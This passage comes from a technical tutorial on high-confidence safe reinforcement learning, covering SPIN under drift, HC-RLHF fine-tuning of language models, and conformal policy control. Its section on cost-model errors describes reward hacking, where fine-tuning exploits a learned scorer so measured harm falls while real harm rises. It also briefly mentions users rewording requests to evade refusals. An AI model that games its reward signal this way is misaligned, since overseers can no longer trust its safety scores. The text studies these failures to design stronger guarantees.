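The third step is difficult because there is only one history. SPIN creates artificial ones with a method called the *wild bootstrap*. If the estimate for day 80 is 12 euros above the fitted curve, an artificial history places it 12 euros above or 12 below with equal probability, and treats every other day the same way. The algorithm refits the curve to each artificial history and calculates the bounds from the spread of the resulting forecasts. This method accommodates some days being much noisier than others, which is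 common with importance weights. The bounds are correct only in the limit of a long history, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian.

### What SPIN assumes about the trend

No algorithm can forecast an environment that may change arbitrarily between episodes. Chandak and colleagues show that the common restriction of limiting how much the transition probabilities and rewards can change between episodes is too weak to help. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between −1 and 1, a total change of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can alter a policy's expected return by 3.8 from one episode to the next, when the best possible return is 20.

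They assume instead that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve built from a fixed set of shapes, such as waves of different lengths, plus independent noise. They also assume that the policy's own actions don't cause the drift. The first assumption fails if a competitor opens across the street, and the second if customers stop coming because the baker keeps running out of bread. A user can check how well the curve fits past data, but not whether the trend will continue.

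Forecasting also makes false records near the end of the ledger more dangerous. If the baker fits a straight line to 200 days of records and extends it to day 230, an error in the last day's record changes the forecast almost five times as much as it would change a simple average.

### Slow drift is more dangerous than fast drift

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests changed with the seasons. The old policy was nearly optimal at the start, and δ was 0.05. They averaged the results over 1,000 settings of the tuning parameters. The table shows how often each method violated the guarantee:

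| Method | No drift | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that ignores drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary safety test did worst when the drift was slow. Fast drift makes the estimates vary more, which widens the margins, so the test rejects more new policies and keeps the old one more often. Slow drift leaves the margins narrow enough for the test to accept new policies on outdated evidence.

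SPIN slightly exceeded the 5% limit at the two higher drift speeds, possibly because its bounds are approximate or because it reuses test data in later tests, as Daedalus2 does. SPIN gained less than the ordinary test when there was no drift (0.62 compared with 0.85 on the researchers' scale), but more than twice as much under slow drift (0.28 compared with 0.12).

They also ran SPIN on a diabetes simulator in which the patient's sensitivity to insulin changed over time. Performance didn't exactly follow the assumed kind of curve, but SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5%. The ordinary test achieved similar average gains but violated the guarantee much more often.

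### Using the calendar instead of a trend

In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) criticise the forecasting method that SPIN builds on. They argue that a curve fitted to past dates often predicts the future badly, and that splitting the data into many short periods makes each period's estimate noisy. Their estimator instead gives extra weight to records that share a feature with the target date, such as the day of the week or the season.

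To predict next Saturday's takings, for example, the baker would give each past Saturday a weight of 7 and every other day a weight of 0, on top of the usual importance weights. A separate model of the rewards, fitted to all the days, corrects for other differences between past Saturdays and the next one. The method now assumes that this model captures whatever has changed between Saturdays, and any change it misses biases the estimate. A more specific feature, such as Saturdays in December, makes the records more comparable but leaves fewer of them.

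In experiments with synthetic and real recommendation data, the estimator was substantially more accurate than existing methods, including the one SPIN builds on. But it applies to one-step decisions and gives no confidence bound, so a Seldonian algorithm that used it to find a candidate policy would need another method for the safety test.

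## Fine-tuning language models under a high-confidence constraint

The baker could never find out how a past customer would have responded to a different loaf, but a new language model can answer prompts that users wrote for the old one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use this to build a Seldonian algorithm called HC-RLHF.

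In this setting, a language model is a policy. The state is the prompt x, the action is the whole response y, and the episode ends there. Nobody records a reward when a model answers a question, so developers have to learn rewards from human judgements.

### Scores for helpfulness and harm

Fine-tuning from human preferences starts with a *base model* that has learned to follow instructions from examples. People compare pairs of its responses to the same prompt, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score r(x, y) such that

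Pr(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

When one response scores one point higher than another, people prefer it 73% of the time, and when it scores three points higher, they prefer it 95% of the time. Fine-tuning then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses, with a penalty for moving far from the base model.

With a single score, helpful answers can make up for dangerous ones, as the insulin example showed. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) therefore has people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful. The judgements about harm train a *cost model*, C(x, y), and fine-tuning maximises the average reward while trying to keep the average cost at or below zero. In experiments with human judges, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) found that agents trained on separate judgements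 of success and safety did better on both than agents trained on overall preferences.

Safe RLHF doesn't limit the probability that the finished model exceeds the cost limit. HC-RLHF adds such a limit.

### How HC-RLHF works

The user chooses a cost limit τ, which is zero or lower, and a failure probability δ. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
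2. Fine-tune a candidate on the training prompts under a limit stricter than τ.
3. Let the candidate answer the test prompts, score its responses with the cost model, and use the t-test to calculate an upper bound on its average cost.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most τ, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise.

Suppose the responses to 4,000 test prompts have an average cost of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 5. At δ = 0.1 the margin is 0.10, so the upper bound is −0.10 and the candidate passes at τ = 0. With only 100 test prompts, the margin would be 0.65 and the algorithm would return NSF.

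The stricter limit in the second step makes it more likely that the candidate will pass. During training, the algorithm requires

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_m/√m. Here B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of test prompts, and t_B and t_m are the t-test's percentiles for those sample sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, K is about 0.5. In the example, training would aim for an average cost of −2.5, although −0.10 is enough to pass the test. Most of that caution comes from the small training batches.

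The algorithm enforces this limit by subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward, and it raises the multiple whenever the candidate exceeds the limit. The standard deviation gives very harmful responses more weight. At K = 0.5, each extra point of cost counts twice as much for a response whose cost is two standard deviations above the average as for a response of average cost.

The test in the printed algorithm mistakenly compares the bound on the average cost with 0 instead of τ, so it matches the stated guarantee only when τ = 0. With τ = −4, a model with an average cost of −1 could pass.

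### Why the test needs no importance weights

The baker needed importance weights because her records came from the old policy. If HC-RLHF had to rely on the old model's responses, the weights would be very large. If the new model made each token (a word or part of a word) in a 100-token response 10% more probable than the old model did, that response's weight would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

HC-RLHF avoids this because the prompts don't depend on the model. The candidate can generate new answers to the test prompts, and the cost model can score them even though no person has seen them. The average cost of those answers is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected cost. The same approach would be harder for a long conversation, because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. Someone would have to simulate the user or let real people talk to the untested model.

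HC-RLHF is quasi-Seldonian when it uses a t-test. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a known range for the costs. If the costs in the example lay between −20 and 20, the margin would rise from 0.10 to 0.68.

### Experiments on three small models

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B. They compared HC-RLHF with the base models and with Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models as HC-RLHF.

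According to the cost model, HC-RLHF produced far fewer harmful responses than Safe RLHF. Where both responses were safe, the reward model preferred HC-RLHF's 70% of the time for LLaMa3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, also judged responses to 100 new prompts:

| HC-RLHF against | Judged on | LLaMa3.2-3B: wins / ties / losses | Qwen2.5-3B: wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
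| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 55 / 15 / 30 | 57 / 14 / 29 |
| Safe RLHF | Harmlessness | 46 / 25 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |
| Base model | Helpfulness | 87 / 2 / 11 | 87 / 1 / 12 |
| Base model | Harmlessness | 85 / 8 / 7 | 81 / 8 / 11 |

The advantage over the base models is clear, but the advantage in harmlessness over Safe RLHF is less certain. If the two LLaMa models were equally harmless, a split at least as uneven as 46 to 29 would occur about 6% of the time. The gain in helpfulness over Safe RLHF is surprising, because a stricter cost limit can't raise the highest reward a model could achieve. The gain probably reflects how well each training run went.

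To measure the failure rate, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and τ = 0, each time training on 1,000 resampled prompts. Every candidate passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. Even if the runs were independent, 30 successes would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 9.5%, just under the allowed 10%. The test also had no bad candidates to reject, so the experiment provides more evidence about the cautious training than about the test.

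They also tried five cost limits on LLaMa3.2-3B, with one run of each method per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. If the software used the test as printed, with a threshold of 0, the cautious training must have caused this difference too.

### The missing zero

HC-RLHF's guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

for prompts x from the same distribution as the data and responses y from the returned model. The base model doesn't appear in this inequality. If its average cost is −3 and τ = 0, HC-RLHF may return a model with an average cost of −1, which is more harmful.

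τ is also hard to interpret. People only said which of two responses was more harmful, and the formula for their preferences depends only on the difference between the two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would fit their answers equally well, but it could turn a safe model into an unsafe one at τ = 0. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, which helps to fix the zero point, but Chittepu and colleagues left those terms out.

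### Requiring the new model to be no worse than the base model

A developer can solve both problems by comparing the new model with the base model on each prompt. Let y₀ be the base model's response and define

g(π) = E[C(x, y) − C(x, y₀)].

The algorithm then has both models answer the same test prompts, calculates the difference in cost for each prompt, and returns the new model only if the upper bound on the average difference is at most zero. Adding the same amount to both models' costs on a prompt doesn't change the difference, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt.

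Using the same prompts for both models also reduces the margin. The response to a request for help with a burglary might have a cost of 7 with the base model and 6 with the new one, while the response to a request for a recipe might have costs of −7.5 and −8. The costs vary widely between prompts, but the differences between the models are only −1 and −0.5. If each model's costs have a standard deviation of 5 and the two models' costs have a correlation of 0.8, then with 4,000 prompts and δ = 0.1, the margin for the average difference is 0.064. Bounding each model's average separately, at δ = 0.05 each, would give a combined margin of 0.26.

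The original guarantee about returns works in the same way, with g(π) = E[r(x, y₀) − r(x, y)]. A developer could require both guarantees, each with its own δ.

If the developer plans several updates, y₀ should still come from the original base model each time, so that small losses don't accumulate. Checking each type of prompt separately also helps. *TAME* tested this by having a language model repeatedly edit the prompt for a set of reasoning tasks. When edits only had to raise the average score, performance on at least one category of task broke down in 13 of 30 runs, even though the average rose. When every category also had to stay close to its starting level, this happened in none of the 30 runs.

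### Harm that an average can hide

A limit on the average cost allows some very harmful responses, just as the baker's guarantee allowed a rare 300-euro loss. Comparing the average with the base model's doesn't prevent such responses either.

In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove that a limit on the average worsening can still let some prompts get much worse. For example, if the average may worsen by up to 0.1, nearly 10% of prompts can worsen by more than 1. They instead limit how many prompts get much worse. For each prompt in a safety dataset, they measure how much fine-tuning reduces the probability of a known safe response. In their main experiments, this probability may fall by more than about 10% on at most 5% of the prompts. Their training method changes an update only when the update would threaten this limit. It did better than existing defences when half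 the fine-tuning data were harmful.

This limit applies to the prompts used in training, and Entesari and Fazlyab don't give a confidence bound for new ones. A Seldonian test could add one. With 5,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin is 1.7 percentage points, so the test would accept a model if the model did much worse on at most 3.2% of those prompts.

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, limit the probability that a new person does worse than under the status quo. For example, a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount improves the average outcome but would break a 5% limit on harm. The main difficulty in medicine is that nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment. A developer can compare the original and fine-tuned models' answers to the same prompt, although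 someone still has to judge which is worse.

### Errors in the cost model

HC-RLHF guarantees a low average score from the cost model, and the cost model can be wrong. Suppose it gives confident but false medical advice a cost of −3, when a careful judge would give it 5, and correctly gives every other response −1. Fine-tuning may then increase the share of false advice:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
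|---|---|---|
| Share of false medical advice | 2% | 20% |
| Average cost, according to the cost model | −1.04 | −1.40 |
| Average cost, according to the careful judge | −0.88 | 0.20 |

The cost model's scores improve while the true average cost rises above zero. The test uses the same cost model, so more test prompts would only increase the algorithm's confidence in the wrong answer. Comparing with the base model doesn't help either.

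Such errors are partly systematic, because fine-tuning favours responses that the models score too generously. *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback* calls this "reward hacking" and describes it as a weakness of fine-tuning with a learned reward model. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a learned reward can keep rising while the quality of the responses falls, and the penalty for moving far from the base model is meant to limit this. They can't measure the size of the problem from their 30 runs, because they used the cost model to decide whether each result was safe. The comparisons by GPT-4o mini are a partial check, because that model wasn't used in the training.

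People could judge the candidate's responses directly. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), human evaluators say during training whether each sampled output is harmless. A safety test could use the same kind of judgement. Suppose the limit is 5% harmful responses, the evaluators judge 3% of responses harmful, and δ = 0.1. Passing the test would then take about 2,900 responses under Hoeffding's inequality. The guarantee would depend on the evaluators instead of the cost model, and they would have to judge a new set of responses for every candidate.

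In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present POSTPI, an algorithm that learns from preference data alone. It is designed to have at most a probability δ of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, which it never observes. They tested it on simulated control tasks in Safety Gymnasium, not on language models.

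### Changes in the prompts

The proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after the model's release. Suppose the average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 4 on harmful requests. If 5% of prompts are harmful requests, the overall average is −0.75. For the same model, the average rises to 0 if the share is 20% and to 0.25 if it is 25%.

Chittepu and colleagues mention that users may reword requests to get around a model's refusals. Such rewording is worse than ordinary drift because users are looking for prompts on which the model fails. Prinster and colleagues, whose conformal policy control also assumes a stable mix of prompts, suggest monitoring for changes and recalibrating when they occur.

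### Conformal policy control

Instead of accepting or rejecting a candidate, conformal policy control looks for a policy between a safe one, π₀, and an optimised one, π₁. For each response, it compares the two probabilities and limits their ratio to β:

π_β(y|x) is proportional to the smaller of π₁(y|x) and β × π₀(y|x).

Suppose a model can answer a medical question in three ways:

| Response | Safe policy | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | Optimised policy |
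|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer the user to a doctor | 70% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Give general advice | 25% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Recommend a specific dose | 5% | 10% | 20% | 60% |

For β = 2, the smaller values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives the probabilities in the table. If recommending a dose breaks a rule and the user tolerates this in 10% of responses, the best choice is β = 0.5.

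In practice the user doesn't know which responses will break the rule, so the algorithm estimates the risk from the safe policy's records, using importance weights. It starts with a small β and increases it until the estimated risk would exceed α, the user's tolerance. As a safety margin, the estimate includes an imaginary record with the worst possible loss. With 100 equally weighted records and α = 0.05, the records may contain at most four violations, because (4 + 1)/101 is just under 5%.

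The algorithm uses the same records to choose β and to estimate the risk, which could make a policy look safer than it is. Prinster and colleagues account for this with a stability term. For losses between 0 and 1 and α below one half, they prove that

expected loss ≤ α + (1 − α)ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one record is replaced by another. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.069. The proof requires exact weights, which are too expensive to calculate, so the software approximates them.

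The method also requires a starting policy whose expected loss is already at most α. HC-RLHF doesn't, but if it returns NSF, the developer is left with the base model, whose expected loss may exceed α.

Prinster and colleagues tested conformal policy control on three kinds of problem:

- When choosing training data for three prediction tasks, it kept violations at the 20% target. In some cases the resulting predictions were more accurate than those from the unrestricted method.
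- A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences in a test designed to resemble the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts, but such limits still allow most proposals to fail.
- In a search for the highest point of a mathematical function, it kept violations well below the 40% limit and did about as well as the unrestricted method, or better.

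None of these experiments tested harmful answers from a chatbot. Prinster and colleagues did control false claims in medical answers, but with a related method that filters the claims and leaves the policy unchanged.

### Two kinds of guarantee

An algorithm can meet either guarantee, the Seldonian one on the failure probability or the conformal one on the expected loss, without meeting the other. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of responses to be harmful and is choosing between two algorithms, with α and δ both set to 0.05 and no stability term:

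| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual result | 2% harmful, on 80% of datasets | 4% harmful, on 96% of datasets |
| Bad result | 15% harmful, on 20% of datasets | 60% harmful, on 4% of datasets |
| Expected share of harmful responses | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Probability of exceeding the 5% limit | 20% | 4% |
| Meets the expected-loss guarantee | Yes | No |
| Meets the Seldonian guarantee | No | Yes |

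Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither type of guarantee is better in every respect. They argue that high-probability bounds are more conservative but protect against worst-case outcomes, while bounds on the expected loss are tighter on average but allow occasional violations. The claim about worst-case outcomes needs a qualification, since Algorithm B's bad policies give harmful answers 60% of the time.

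A user can get either guarantee from the other by choosing stricter settings. If the expected share of harmful responses is at most 0.25%, the probability that a policy gives more than 5% harmful responses is at most 0.0025 / 0.05 = 5%. In the other direction, a Seldonian algorithm with a limit of 2.5% and δ = 0.025 keeps the expected share below 0.975 × 0.025 + 0.025 × 1 ≈ 4.9%, even if every failure produces a model whose answers are all harmful. Starting from 5% in each case, the first conversion divides the tolerance by 20, while the second only halves the limit and δ.
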